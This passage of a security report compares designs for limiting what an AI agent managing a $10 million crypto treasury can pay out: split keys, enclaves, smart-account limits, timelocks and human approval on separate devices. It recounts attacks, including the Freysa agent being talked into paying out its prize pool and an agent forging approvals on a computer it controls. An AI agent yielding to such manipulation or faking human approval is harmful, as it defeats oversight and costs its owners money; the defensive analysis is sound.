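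In the same month, Verichains (2023), a security company that audits such software, published three attacks called TSSHOCK. On several popular libraries, one dishonest party could recover the full key after one or two signatures without the other parties noticing. Much of the damage came from tss-lib, a library from Binance's BNB Chain. Multichain, THORChain, Threshold Network and others had each built their systems on modified copies of it. Auditors had reported the underlying weakness in 2019 and rated it low severity, and the later fix was insufficient.

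According to Verichains, BNB Chain, THORChain and Taurus, which makes a separate threshold-signing library, had fixed their code by the time of publication. ING Bank's open-source library and the one used by the Swingby project remained vulnerable. Verichains advised users of affected wallets to create new keys and move their funds after patching, because an attacker might already have the old key. Refreshing the shares wouldn't be enough in that case, because it leaves the key unchanged.

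### The theft from THORChain in 2026

On 15 May 2026 a thief used a flaw similar to those of 2023 to take about $10.7 million from THORChain, a network for exchanging coins between blockchains. Its operators, called validators, jointly control five vaults by threshold signature. Anyone can become a validator by putting up a large enough deposit, and the thief had done so two days before the theft.

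In July, THORChain explained that the new validator had contributed a malformed encryption key that looked normal from outside. The validator then made 864 signing attempts fail, and each failure leaked a little of the other validators' key shares. Once it had enough, it rebuilt the vault's private key and signed the withdrawals alone. THORChain traced the attack to three weaknesses in its copy of tss-lib. Binance's developers had fixed two of them in August 2023 and the third in 2024, but THORChain had never adopted those versions. In late 2025, its team had checked whether its software was vulnerable to BitForge and TSSHOCK and concluded that it wasn't.

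THORChain calls the attack a zero-day, one nobody knew of before the thief used it, because no one had published a way to combine the three weaknesses. An outside researcher known as Banteg, whose analysis Blockworks reported, puts more weight on the old copy of the library and the patches it never received. The two accounts are compatible, since the combination may well have been new even though, by THORChain's own description, later versions of the library had fixed all three weaknesses.

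The theft also shows that a mandatory policy party cannot protect funds once a thief can sign without it. THORChain's validators simulate each withdrawal before they sign it and refuse if it would leave the vault short. This check never ran on the stolen funds, because the thief no longer needed anyone else's signature. A second check, which compares the vault's actual balance with its expected one, raised the alarm within minutes, but the money had already gone. The other four vaults were safe because they had separate keys.

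A company chooses its signing parties, so a stranger can't simply join them as the thief joined THORChain. But if the agent's machine holds a share, anyone who takes over that machine gets the thief's position inside the signing protocol. This is a good reason to give the agent no share and have it send requests to the parties that do hold shares.

### Separate operators, clouds and implementations

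Supporters of split signing can accept all this and argue that the remedy is real separation. BlockSec recommends that companies place shares in different locations and security domains, and choose signers from different regions, roles and legal entities. In the treasury, an outside firm could run the policy service on another cloud, with administrators who have no access to the company's systems. No single login would then reach a quorum. The two firms would also have to agree that neither can change the quorum or replace a share alone. Otherwise, a single administrator's account could again bypass the split.

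According to BlockSec, Fireblocks already spreads its key shares across several clouds and keeps them all in one type of protected processor area, Intel's SGX. This protects against a dishonest administrator at one cloud provider, but an attack that works on SGX could affect every share.

Separate implementations are the hardest part of the remedy. Parties to a threshold signature have to follow the same protocol, so one party can't demand an extra proof that the others don't send. Even programs that different teams wrote from scratch would have shared the main BitForge flaw because, as Fireblocks points out, it was in the published protocol they were all following. Separate code would have helped more with mistakes that particular developers added. Multichain, for instance, had cut the repetitions in one proof from 128 to 1 to make it faster.

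A company can avoid this problem by combining the two methods. THORChain is considering vaults that need two signatures, each from a threshold group that uses a different kind of cryptography. A thief who rebuilt one key, as happened in May, would still lack the other. The company would have to keep both signing systems running, since every payment would stop if either failed. If the same validators ran both systems on the same machines, an attacker who controlled enough of those machines could still produce both signatures.

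## The case for putting policy and key inside one protected machine

Splitting the key still leaves the policy check and the signature on different machines, with a network between them. Supporters of another design would put both in one small program and run it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area protected by the processor. Only that program would hold the key. Software elsewhere then couldn't alter a payment after the check, and no caller could get a signature without passing the check.

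Turnkey, which sells a signing service of this kind, argues in *Agentic security* that an agent should be able to request payments but never have final authority over the money. It says that its advantage over competitors is that "policy is part of the protected signing architecture", and that protecting the key alone doesn't stop a manipulated agent from using it.

### The gap between the check and the signature

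Suppose the treasury's agent asks to pay a supplier $18,000 and attaches the transaction for signing. If the policy engine reads only the agent's description, the attached transaction could pay $10 million to a stranger and still pass. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment protocol for agents that avoids this. The component that holds the key applies the rules to the amount and recipient it reads from the data it is about to sign. It won't sign a bare fingerprint, because the amount and recipient can't be read from one. If it can't read a transaction, it sends the transaction to a person.

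Simultaneous requests can also break a spending limit. Suppose the agent has spent $10,000 of its $50,000 daily limit and sends two requests for $30,000 at the same moment. If both checks read the day's total before either updates it, both payments pass, bringing the total to $70,000. The remedy in Alqithami's survey, which compares fingerprints of the transaction before and after the check, wouldn't help, because nobody has altered either payment. AESP checks the budget and reserves the amount in a single step, with no other request in between. The reservation stays once a signature has left the component, because the agent could still submit the signed payment later.

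A single program makes both precautions easier to write, but a careless programmer could still leave them out.

### How close the policy sits to the agent

The weakest arrangement keeps the rule inside the agent. In November 2024, an agent called Freysa held a prize pool worth about $47,000 and had instructions never to transfer money. After 481 failed attempts by the public, one message led it to redefine its own transfer function and pay out the whole pool, according to Turnkey.

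A software library with fixed rules is a better place for the policy. But if the library runs in the agent's process, the agent's code can usually reach the signing function. Malicious code in a package the agent has installed could call that function and bypass the policy.

AESP's guarantee rests on a deployment assumption, which Wang labels DA1, that every signing request passes through the policy engine. If a compromised agent can call the signing functions directly, the guarantee is void. AESP can't ensure by itself that DA1 holds, because that depends on how the company sets up the environment around AESP.

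To meet the condition, Wang recommends moving both the policy and the key into a separate worker or subprocess on the agent's host. The agent can send requests to the worker but can't read its memory. The worker keeps its rules and running totals where the agent can't change them, for example in a file owned by a different operating-system account. Wang proposes to test whether AESP's eight checks block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions while stopping or escalating at most 5% of legitimate ones.

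This protects against a compromised agent but does little against a compromised host. Someone with administrator rights on the machine can replace the worker's program or read the key from its memory. Wang accepts that the key is no longer isolated if an attacker can modify the compiled program or exploit a flaw in the host's software.

A separate TEE that contains the policy and the signer should keep out even the host's administrator. The administrator can still stop every payment by refusing to pass requests on, but can't read the key or sign anything the policy forbids.

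### From start-up to signature in Turnkey's design

Turnkey (2025) describes such a system in unusual detail, and the steps below come from the company's own account. The system runs on Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. They have no disk or network connection of their own and can communicate only with the host computer.

When an enclave starts, Amazon's hardware records fingerprints of the software it loads, and changing a single byte would change them. Every enclave first loads the same small operating system, QuorumOS. It then receives the application, such as the signer, with a manifest that lists the application's fingerprint and the people who may approve it. QuorumOS continues only if the fingerprint matches and enough of those people have signed the manifest. Turnkey's *Verifiable Foundations* (2025) gives two out of three as an example.

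In the next step, attestation, the enclave creates a new key pair and produces a signed document containing the start-up fingerprints, the manifest's fingerprint and the new public key. A chain of certificates connects the document's signature to an Amazon root certificate. Anyone who trusts that certificate can verify, without access to the machine, which software the enclave loaded.

The application receives its master secret only after that. Several operators each hold a share of the secret, and the company's example requires three of five shares. Each operator compares the document with a manifest they have already reviewed, then encrypts their share with the enclave's new public key so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave combines the shares and starts the application. Unlike threshold signing, this assembles the complete secret in one place, where the TEE has to protect it.

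The fingerprints are of little use unless people know which source code they represent. Two computers that compile the same source code usually produce slightly different programs, and a person can't tell by looking whether a difference is harmless. Turnkey therefore uses StageX, a build system that produces an identical program every time. Operators build each release themselves and compare the result with the attestation before they post their shares, according to an article for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, by Turnkey's chief technology officer and an Amazon engineer.

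A payment request then passes through several enclaves. The agent signs the request, and an ordinary server, which Turnkey treats as untrusted, carries it. One enclave reads the amount and destination from the transaction. The policy engine, in another enclave, verifies the agent's signature, applies the customer's rules and issues a signed decision that includes the request. The signer, in a third enclave, verifies the decision, decrypts the customer's key and signs the transaction that the decision contains. If the server substitutes another transaction, the decision's signature no longer matches.

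Turnkey runs the check and the signature in two protected programs joined by a signed message. This protects against anyone who controls the server between them just as well as a single program would.

Enforcing the treasury's daily limit requires a running total of the day's payments. Turnkey's policy engine keeps no memory between requests, so it can check the size of one payment but must get the total from elsewhere. Another enclave signs and dates the customer's stored data so that a database administrator can't edit it, and the system rejects versions older than a fixed age. If a company kept its running total in that data, an attacker who controlled the database could presumably present an older version that was recent enough to be accepted but left out the last several payments. AESP avoids this by keeping the total in the same worker as the key.

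### When policy and signer fail together

One objection to this design is that it deliberately makes the policy engine and the signer fail together. How much that matters depends on what the design replaces.

The original treasury had about a 5.2% chance of loss each year. If the company puts the policy and the key in one program that attackers defeat in 5% of years, that chance is 5%. Merging them sacrifices almost no protection, since the signer alone could already pay out the full $10 million.

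However, a merged program is larger than a signer because it must also read transactions and apply rules. If this extra code adds a separate 5% chance of a fatal flaw each year, the yearly risk rises from 5% to about 9.75%. Supporters therefore insist on keeping the program small.

Putting the policy engine and the signer in separate enclaves doesn't avoid this addition. According to Turnkey, the signer acts on any ruling the policy engine has signed, as long as the customer's data are valid and recent. An attacker who controlled the policy engine could therefore approve a payment nobody had requested, or an export of the key, which the signer would encrypt so that only the attacker could read it. With that copy, the attacker could spend the money even after losing control of the policy engine.

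The stricter treasury required signatures from three independent components, and the chance of losing all three in a given year was 1 in 8,000. A single protected program, with a 5% chance, is 400 times as risky. Supporters can fairly answer that few companies make their components that independent.

The objection extends beyond the two components, because many deployments also rely on one chip maker's attestation keys, one cloud and one release process. In Turnkey's case, Amazon supplies the protected hardware, runs the data centres and vouches for the attestations. Turnkey acknowledges this: "We trust AWS attestations because we trust Amazon as infrastructure operators." Requiring three operators to release their shares would give little protection against a forged attestation, because all three rely on the same chain of signatures. One forgery could deceive them all into encrypting their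 shares for the attacker's machine.

### The hardware attacks of 2025 and 2026

Researchers showed in 2025 that attestation keys can be stolen from widely used server processors. Their three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, all use an interposer, a small device placed between a memory module and the motherboard. The processor encrypts the protected memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can learn something about the contents.

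Researchers at KU Leuven and the universities of Birmingham and Durham developed the Battering RAM attack, SecurityWeek reported. The device used in the attack cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, and the attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. Intel acknowledges that the attack let the researchers read and write memory protected by its SGX technology. The attack also worked against SEV-SNP, AMD's system for protecting whole virtual machines.

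WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads memory. Its equipment cost about $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). SecurityWeek reported that the researchers extracted a machine's SGX attestation key within 45 minutes. Both attacks were limited to DDR4, an older generation of memory.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to DDR5 memory, which the newest servers use. The equipment reportedly cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also has to compromise the operating system's kernel.

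The researchers took an attestation key from an Intel server that still had Intel's fully trusted status. With it they could sign SGX reports, and reports for TDX, Intel's system for whole virtual machines, for programs that had no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's latest processors, and passed Nvidia's attestation for protected graphics processors by presenting a report from a different computer.

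One of the targets Chuang and colleagues attacked was Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential contracts. It keeps the same master key in the TEE of every participating machine, so adding machines only gives attackers more places to steal it. Chuang and colleagues obtained the key through one machine and could then read the whole network's confidential data.

The chip makers don't plan to fix this. Intel repeated in a security announcement, also called *TEE.fail* (2025), that it doesn't promise its products will resist such physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for offering no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), Sakurai considers waiting for a hardware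 fix unrealistic.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) demonstrates an attack that needs no physical access. It extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The attacker must already control the host's software and be able to change its firmware, but a TEE should withstand an attacker with that access. AMD normally limits the damage from a stolen key by giving each new firmware version a new key. Someone with the underlying secret can calculate the keys for every version, so an update no longer restores trust in that processor.

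Shen and Qin demonstrated their attack only on Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. AMD acknowledged the first of the two flaws they combined and issued a security brief about it. Shen and Qin also describe Fabricked and StackWarp, two other recent software attacks on SEV-SNP. AMD has responded to such attacks with firmware and processor updates.

### Which attackers the design still stops

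Supporters reply that physical access is hard to get in a guarded data centre, that a small program is easier to verify, and that any change to the rules or the code can require a quorum. The table shows how these points apply to the treasury.

| Attacker | Result if policy and key are in a TEE |
|---|---|
| Controls the agent | Can pay at most $50,000 a day, to approved addresses |
| Administers the host | Can stop payments but can't read the key, unless the hardware has a flaw such as Milan's |
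| Is one dishonest operator at the signing company | Can't replace the code or assemble the master secret alone |
| Owns a vulnerable server and has extracted its attestation key | Can impersonate the protected machine unless someone checks which machine it is |
| Can touch the guarded server | Meets no barrier except the guards, if the hardware is vulnerable |
| Finds a serious flaw in the approved program | May be able to take everything while the attestation remains valid |

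The guards matter only if the operators who release the key can tell the guarded server from one in an attacker's home. Ordinary attestation shows that the processor is genuine and what code it has loaded, but not where it is. This is a serious weakness in blockchain networks that anyone can join with their own machine, because the person with physical access may be the attacker.

Under Sakurai's proposal, the organisation that owns the servers signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and a verifier compares the certificate with the attestation. The comparison took about five extra milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware. Intel and AMD have similar schemes, though AMD's is mainly for cloud providers. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting checks on a machine's location or identity.

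These checks have two limits. Sakurai does not cover attackers who can touch the organisation's own machines, such as a dishonest technician or someone who tampered with the hardware before delivery. A software attack like the one on Milan could also get around the check. An intruder who stole the attestation secret of a server inside the guarded building could forge a report carrying an identifier that the owner had certified, and the report would pass until the owner noticed and revoked the certificate.

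Amazon certifies only the Nitro Enclaves that it owns and operates, so a valid attestation implies that the machine belongs to Amazon. The three interposer attacks were on Intel and AMD processors and didn't test Nitro, so they don't show whether Nitro would resist someone with access to Amazon's servers.

### Who can change the rules and the code

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is correct. If the approved signer contains a flaw, its fingerprint is the same before and after an attacker exploits it. Auditors are more likely to find the flaw first if the program is small and they can read its code. According to its documentation, Turnkey plans to open-source more of its system over time. For any part that remains private, customers can confirm that the fingerprint hasn't changed but can't match it to code they have read.

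Turnkey also claims that no single developer can alter or deploy an enclave. This is plausible if the people who approve manifests and hold shares use separate devices and review what they approve. If one administrator manages all their devices, that person can defeat the quorum, as with key shares under one login.

The customer's own administrators are a more immediate risk. At Turnkey, a group of users called the root quorum can approve any action, and the policy engine then skips the customer's policies. A new account starts with a root quorum of one person. If the treasury kept that setting, a thief with that person's credentials could pay out $10 million even if the hardware, code and attestation all worked correctly.

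Turnkey advises customers to move to a larger quorum of root users, such as two out of three. An agent should never be a root user. If each root user has an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year, a two-of-three quorum reduces the yearly risk from 1% with one root user to about 0.03%.

The way policies combine also affects how much damage one careless change can do. In Turnkey's system, a rule that forbids a payment overrides any rule that allows it. In AESP, a payment passes if any of the agent's policies allows it, so a single broad policy cancels the narrow ones. Wang therefore requires the owner to confirm a higher limit with a fingerprint or face scan, and the worker accepts only changes that the owner's device has signed. This protects the rules from the agent but makes the device a root of trust. Wang concedes that all of AESP's guarantees are void if an attacker controls the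 owner's phone.

A quorum also slows repairs. If someone reports a flaw in the signer, the operators have to build the new version, compare it with the attestation, approve it and post their shares before the fix takes effect. The company should be able to stop payments before then, so its kill switch needs a lower approval threshold than its software updates.

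## The case for limits enforced by the system that accepts the signature

Split keys and protected machines are meant to stop an attacker from obtaining a valid signature. If they fail, an ordinary blockchain account will pay $10 million to a stranger, because the ledger checks only the signature. Supporters of a different design would keep the treasury in a smart account whose code rejects any payment above the daily limit or to an unapproved address, however many valid signatures come with it. An attacker who controlled the agent, the policy engine and the signer could then steal only what the limit allows.

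Trail of Bits' *Safer cold storage on Ethereum* (2025) makes this case for cryptocurrency exchanges. In an ordinary multisig account, an attacker who obtains enough signatures can take everything, as happened at the exchange Bybit. Extra signers make such a theft less likely but don't limit how much is taken. Trail of Bits' *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* (2025) cites an estimate from the analysis company Chainalysis that compromised keys accounted for 43.8% of the money stolen in hacks in 2024. Trail of Bits sells audits and design reviews, so it has an interest in the remedy it recommends.

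### One payment through a smart account

Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs, has two kinds of account. A private key controls an ordinary account, which has no rules of its own. A program controls a contract account, which can enforce rules but can't start a transaction by itself. The *ERC-4337* standard lets a company use a contract account as its main account.

Suppose the agent is paying the supplier's $18,000 invoice. It composes a UserOperation, a request that specifies the company's account, the action, a serial number and the maximum fees. The signer signs a fingerprint of the request, the ledger's identification number and the address of the EntryPoint, a shared program that handles these requests. Including the ledger number and EntryPoint address prevents anyone from reusing the signature on another ledger or with another version of the EntryPoint.

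The request then goes to a bundler, a computer that collects requests from many accounts and submits them together for a fee. The bundler simulates the checks and drops any request that fails them. On the ledger, the EntryPoint calls a function in the company's account, validateUserOp, which verifies the signature and pays the fee. This function can also set a start time and an expiry time for the request. The EntryPoint calls the account again to make the payment only if validateUserOp accepts the request.

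The standard lets each account's developers decide what counts as authorisation. They can require two signatures, for example, or reject any destination that isn't on an approved list.

The daily limit needs more care because the EntryPoint validates every request in a bundle before it executes any of them. Trail of Bits' *Six mistakes in ERC-4337 smart accounts* (2026) warns developers not to store data during validation and rely on it during execution, since another request may overwrite it. The running total is safer in the function that makes the payment. The ledger executes payments one at a time, so if two requests arrive together and the limit has room for only one, the other fails. The account still pays the fee for the failed request, so an attacker with a valid key could waste some of its money.

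### Session keys

The company can give its signer a session key instead of the key that owns the account. It registers the session key in the account along with that key's rules, such as a cap, a list of destinations and an expiry date. Alqithami's survey calls this pattern delegated execution. A thief who copies a session key that expires on Friday can't use it on Saturday, and the company can revoke the key sooner.

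Ethereum's *ERC-7715*, a draft standard, gives applications a common way to ask a wallet for limited permissions. The *Wallet Client actions reference* for MetaMask, a widely used wallet, shows a recurring token allowance with an expiry rule. In the main example in MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions*, the application uses a session account that holds no tokens and exists only to request and use permissions. Someone who steals that account's key gets only its permissions. The standard doesn't fix a list of rules, so the protection depends on which rules each wallet supports.

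A cap on each key doesn't limit the account as a whole. If ten agents each have a session key with a daily limit of $50,000, and the company keeps all ten keys on one server, an intruder on that server can take $500,000 a day. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of agents and blockchains, therefore requires limits to hold even when an agent combines transactions that are each allowed. In the treasury, the account would need one limit covering all its keys.

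### What a joint compromise costs

Suppose the account pays out at most $50,000 in any 24 hours, and an attacker controls the agent, the policy engine and the signer. If the company notices after two days and freezes the account, it loses at most $100,000 instead of $10 million. To get any of that money, the attacker must also control an approved address.

The amount an attacker can take depends on how the account defines a day. If a $50,000 daily limit resets at midnight, an attack that runs from Monday evening to Wednesday evening covers parts of three days and can take $150,000. Trail of Bits points to a rate limiter that works like a bucket, filling at a steady rate up to a maximum. If the bucket holds $50,000 and refills at $50,000 a day, an attacker who finds it full can also take $150,000 in two days.

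The cap limits the loss from a joint compromise but doesn't make one less likely. In the stricter treasury with a beta of 0.2, the yearly chance that all three controls fail together is 0.010064, which means an average loss of about $100,600 a year if the attacker takes everything. If the cap limits the loss to $100,000, the average falls to about $1,000. The cap reduces the loss by a factor of 100 whatever beta is, so it also limits losses from shared causes that nobody has identified.

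However, this assumes that someone notices the theft within two days. A thief who takes $5,000 a day through a plausible supplier might go unnoticed for a year and collect about $1.8 million.

### The key that can change the rules

The company needs to add suppliers and adjust the limit, so someone must hold a key that can change the account's rules. If the company keeps that key in the same cloud account as the other three components, an attacker who takes over the cloud account can lift the limit, add an address and withdraw $10 million. The cloud account is then a cut set with one element. With a 1% chance of takeover each year, the average loss is back to about $100,000 a year.

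*Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* (2026) reports that most current ERC-4337 accounts depend on a single owner key, and shows that their rules can't bind whoever holds it. A token on Ethereum is recorded in the token's own program, which carries out any transfer the company's account orders. The daily limit applies only to payments that pass through the code containing it, so an owner who can make the account send any instruction can order a transfer that bypasses that code. The result covers accounts with one owner key, and accounts that need several keys may do better.

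An attacker may also replace the code. According to the Ethereum standard, most smart accounts are expected to be upgradeable, so whoever controls the upgrades can remove every limit at once. *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* (2025) examines a newer feature that lets an ordinary account run a smart account's code. If the owner signs one malicious authorisation, the attacker's code controls the account. The original private key can always sign such an authorisation, so it remains a cut set however good the smart account's code is.

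Trail of Bits recommends two separate groups of keys. The operations group, which might need two of its three keys to sign, can only pay approved addresses within the limit. The configuration group, which might need four of seven, can only change the rules. ERC-4337 also allows a separate series of serial numbers for administrative requests, so rule changes can proceed alongside payments. The account's code still has to require a different key for each kind of request, because separate serial numbers don't separate the keys.

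### A 48-hour delay on rule changes

A timelock is code that delays an approved change for a fixed time. Suppose the treasury's account delays every rule change by 48 hours, and an attacker has stolen both the payment keys and the configuration keys. At noon on Monday the attacker submits a change that lifts the limit and adds a new address. The old rules apply until noon on Wednesday, so the attacker can take at most $100,000 before then and the remaining $9.9 million afterwards.

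The delay therefore only postpones the theft unless someone sees the pending change and cancels it. The change appears on the ledger as soon as the attacker submits it, so a monitor that compares it with the company's planned changes can raise an alarm within minutes. If the company instead relied on its accountants to notice missing money after two days, it would find out just as the new rules took effect.

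Both the alarm and the power to cancel must be outside the attacker's reach. Trail of Bits gives the power to cancel to a separate role, the cancel guardian, which the company's security team holds. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over the cloud account, and the security team independently misses one attack in 20. The chance of losing the whole treasury is then 0.05% a year, or one year in 2,000. If the alarm and the guardian's key are in that account, the attacker can disable both, and the chance stays at 1%. Removing the guardian must also take 48 hours, or the attacker would remove the guardian first.

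Beanstalk, a stablecoin project, had a one-day delay that nobody monitored, and Trail of Bits calls the resulting hack preventable. Cancelling a malicious change once isn't enough, because an attacker who still has the configuration keys can submit it again, so the company also has to freeze the account and replace the keys.

### Consensys's submission to NIST

In March 2026 Consensys, the company behind MetaMask, submitted comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on how to secure AI agents. It urged NIST to distinguish agents with unrestricted custody of a key from agents that act under a revocable delegation with set limits. Consensys describes agents as software with delegated authority and considers abuse of that authority the main risk. An agent with power over money can do harm without a break-in if it is wrong or subtly manipulated.

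According to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's summary of the comments, more than 80 were substantive. Several organisations, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, asked for at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model.

Consensys has a commercial interest in the distinction because it offers tools for limited delegation. The treasury's figures still support the distinction, because an unrestricted key puts $10 million at risk at once, while a capped session key puts $50,000 a day at risk. But the power to revoke a delegation helps only if the company can still use it during an attack. If the only key that can revoke the delegation is in a cloud account the attacker controls, the attacker may be able to lock the company out. Guidance based on Consensys's distinction would also need to cover who can widen or withdraw a delegation.

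### Limits at banks and cloud services

Companies can use the same approach without a blockchain. A bank can set a daily transfer limit on a company's account and reject any payment that would exceed it, even when the instruction has the right login and security code. Cloud providers let customers attach permissions to a resource, such as a storage folder, and the storage service checks them on every request. Eco's *What Is ERC-7715* compares wallet permissions to OAuth, a common system for giving one application limited access to another. The server that holds the data checks an OAuth token, just as the smart account checks a wallet permission.

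These limits also depend on who can change them. If the finance director can raise the bank's limit online with the same login that approves payments, so can a thief with that login. The administrator of a cloud account can usually edit the permissions on its resources. A bank can require a second person to confirm a higher limit. Its staff may also be able to hold or recover a suspicious payment, which nobody can do on the treasury's ledger. But the company then has to rely on the bank's staff and systems as a root of trust.

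### Harmful payments that the rules allow

An $18,000 payment to an approved supplier for goods that never arrive satisfies every rule in the account. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that a contract on the ledger can enforce a spending limit but can't determine whether a malicious web page manipulated the agent, whether a service was worth paying for, or whether the payment fell within the agent's mandate.

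Gong therefore proposes to divide the policy. Hard limits, such as caps, approved counterparties, time windows and the right to revoke, belong as close to the wallet as possible, where they still apply if the software directing the agent misbehaves. Gong would keep decisions that need judgement off the ledger, such as whether an allowed supplier is appropriate for a particular purchase and when to ask a person. Gong adds that rules on the ledger can be rigid, expensive and too public for an institution's policies. In the treasury, an attacker who could read the rules would know the exact limit and which suppliers to impersonate.

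Under this division, the treasury's policy engine would still compare invoices with purchase orders, while the account enforced the $50,000 limit and the approved list. If the policy engine failed, the account would limit the damage, but nothing else would check the invoices.

### Bugs in the account's code

After auditing dozens of ERC-4337 accounts, Trail of Bits concluded that a single bug "can be as catastrophic as leaking a private key". It describes six recurring mistakes. In the simplest, developers forget to restrict the function that sends money, so anyone can empty the account without a signature. Some accounts check a signature that covers the payment but not the fees, which lets a bundler raise the fees and drain the account. Others accept signatures that aren't tied to one account, so a signature for one of a company's accounts may also work on another with the same owner.

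Suppose the account's code has a 1% chance each year of a flaw that lets someone take everything. That risk alone costs an average of $100,000 a year, slightly more than the cap saves in the stricter treasury. Even with this risk, the cap would reduce the average yearly loss in the original treasury, which has a 5.2% yearly chance of loss, from about $520,000 to about $105,000. To keep bugs rare, Trail of Bits advises companies to build small accounts that perform only a few specific actions, without a general function that can send any instruction.

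Smart accounts also share the EntryPoint. Alqithami notes that this puts critical checks in one place that anyone can audit, but it also means, in the words of the Ethereum standard, "concentrating security risk in the EntryPoint contract". A flaw there is a common cause of failure for every account that trusts it. Project Eleven's *ERC-4337 EntryPoint v0.9* describes a flaw that let attackers make valid requests fail while the user still paid the fee. It didn't allow direct theft, and the version released in November 2025 fixed it. If a worse flaw skipped the signature check, a limit inside the payment function would still hold the loss to $50,000 a day, as long as rule changes still had to wait.

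### Rules that are slow to change

Delays also hold up legitimate changes. A new supplier has to wait 48 hours before it can receive money, and the company can't pay an urgent bill for $60,000 in one day. A repair to the account's code has to wait too, and an attacker who studies the pending repair may discover the flaw before the repair takes effect.

Trail of Bits would match the delay to the risk. New code would get a long delay, routine settings a shorter one, and an emergency pause none. It warns that extra roles and delays create new opportunities for mistakes, and expects pauses to become less useful as attackers hide their transactions until execution. In comments to the US Federal Trade Commission on the Nomad hack, Consensys also objected to prescribing automatic "circuit breakers", calling them "not universally effective".

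The company could instead make the rules permanent. There would then be no key that could change them, and so none for an attacker to steal. But the company also couldn't intervene in an emergency, and if it later needed to switch accounts, the limit would apply to its own withdrawals. Moving the $10 million would take 200 days, and would be possible only if the new account's address was already on the approved list.

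## The case for approval by a person through a separate channel

The limit in the treasury's account blocks an urgent bill for $60,000 just as it blocks a theft. Someone has to be able to approve exceptions, and a person may also notice something odd about an invoice that no fixed rule covers. Supporters of human approval would keep the limit and send every large or unusual request to a person. That person should see what the request actually does, on a device that neither the agent nor its host machine can alter.

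Suppose the finance director instead approves the $60,000 bill by clicking a button on the laptop where the agent runs. An attacker who controls the laptop can show the director the bill while asking the account to pay a stranger $10 million. The attacker can also click the button without showing the director anything.

### Why the approver needs a separate device

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves that a person can't reliably approve an agent's actions using only a computer that the agent fully controls. In the paper's model, every message between the person and the remote service that carries out approved actions passes through that computer. No protocol can guarantee both that the service accepts every approval the person gives and that it never accepts one the person didn't give. The computer sees everything the person receives, so it can work out what an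 approving person would send and send that itself. A memorised password doesn't help, because the person has to type it into the same computer.

A trusted device can solve the problem if the agent can't impersonate the person to the device or the device to the service. The device can recognise the person by showing a code that the agent can't read, or by accepting input that the agent can't fake, such as a press on a physical button. The service can recognise the device by relying on the manufacturer's attestation that the device itself created its key.

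For the treasury, the service is the smart account. The company would register the device's public key in the account, and the account's code would require a signature from that key for any payment above the limit. If only the policy engine checked for this approval, an attacker who controlled the policy engine and the signer could skip it.

A button press doesn't show which payment a director meant to approve. If the agent controls the screen, it can display a $60,000 bill while the device signs a $10 million payment, and the director unknowingly approves the theft. The device therefore needs its own trusted display, or a keypad on which the director types the amount and address.

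Breckenridge and colleagues compared existing devices, including hardware wallets (small devices that hold keys) made by Ledger, with these requirements.

| Device | What it lacks | Can the service rely on its approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger wallet with a key that can't leave it | A purpose-built app | Yes, with that app |
| Ledger wallet with a key derived from the owner's backup phrase | Protection against the owner copying the key | Only if the owner hasn't given the key to the agent |
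| Security key with a button but no screen | A trusted display | No |
| Authenticator app with an "approve" prompt | Proof that the genuine app holds the key | No |
| Codes sent by text message or email | A trusted display, trusted input and an attested key | No |

Breckenridge and colleagues also built Countersign, an approval app for ordinary phones. The phone's secure hardware holds the key and signs only after a fingerprint or face check, and Google or Apple vouches for the app.

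The screen is the weaker part, because software controls everything a phone displays. Countersign has to trust the phone's operating system, and on an iPhone the service can't check whether someone has modified it. Android once offered a confirmation screen drawn by protected hardware, which would have removed this dependence, but it was little used and took a lot of work to maintain, and Google deprecated it.

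### What the display has to show

A trusted screen is of little use if it shows only a hash, the short fingerprint of a transaction. The approver can't read the amount or recipient from it. Comparing it with the fingerprint on the laptop doesn't help if an attacker controls the laptop, because the attacker will make the two match. Recalculating the fingerprint on an independent computer would reveal the substitution, but Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) says it is doubtful that many people do this and unrealistic to expect them to. Approving unreadable data is called blind signing, and it contributed to the Bybit theft.

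The full transaction isn't much easier to read. If the treasury pays in a digital dollar, the transaction's outer destination is the token's program, and the supplier's address is inside the instructions to that program. The amount is in the token's smallest units, so with six decimal places, $60,000 becomes 60,000,000,000. A device that doesn't know the number of decimals can't convert it back.

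*ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), a draft Ethereum standard, supplies the missing information in a separate description file. The file lists the programs and ledgers it applies to, and a wallet must check that the transaction matches them before using the file. The file also gives each instruction a plain verb and specifies how to display the values. The standard's example template is "Send {value} to {to}". For the urgent bill, the device could fill in $60,000 and the supplier's name.

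The supplier's name must come from a source the attacker can't edit, or a stranger's address could appear under a familiar name. Similarly, a transaction that changes the daily limit may contain only the new limit, so the device would need a trustworthy source for the old one to show the director how much is changing.

### Adoption of readable signing in 2026

Ledger introduced this approach in 2023 under the name Clear Signing and handed stewardship to the Ethereum Foundation on 12 May 2026. Bruikman (2026) announced the launch for the Foundation in *Clear Signing* and urged wallet developers to make readable approval the default. Companies including Trezor, MetaMask, WalletConnect and Fireblocks contributed.

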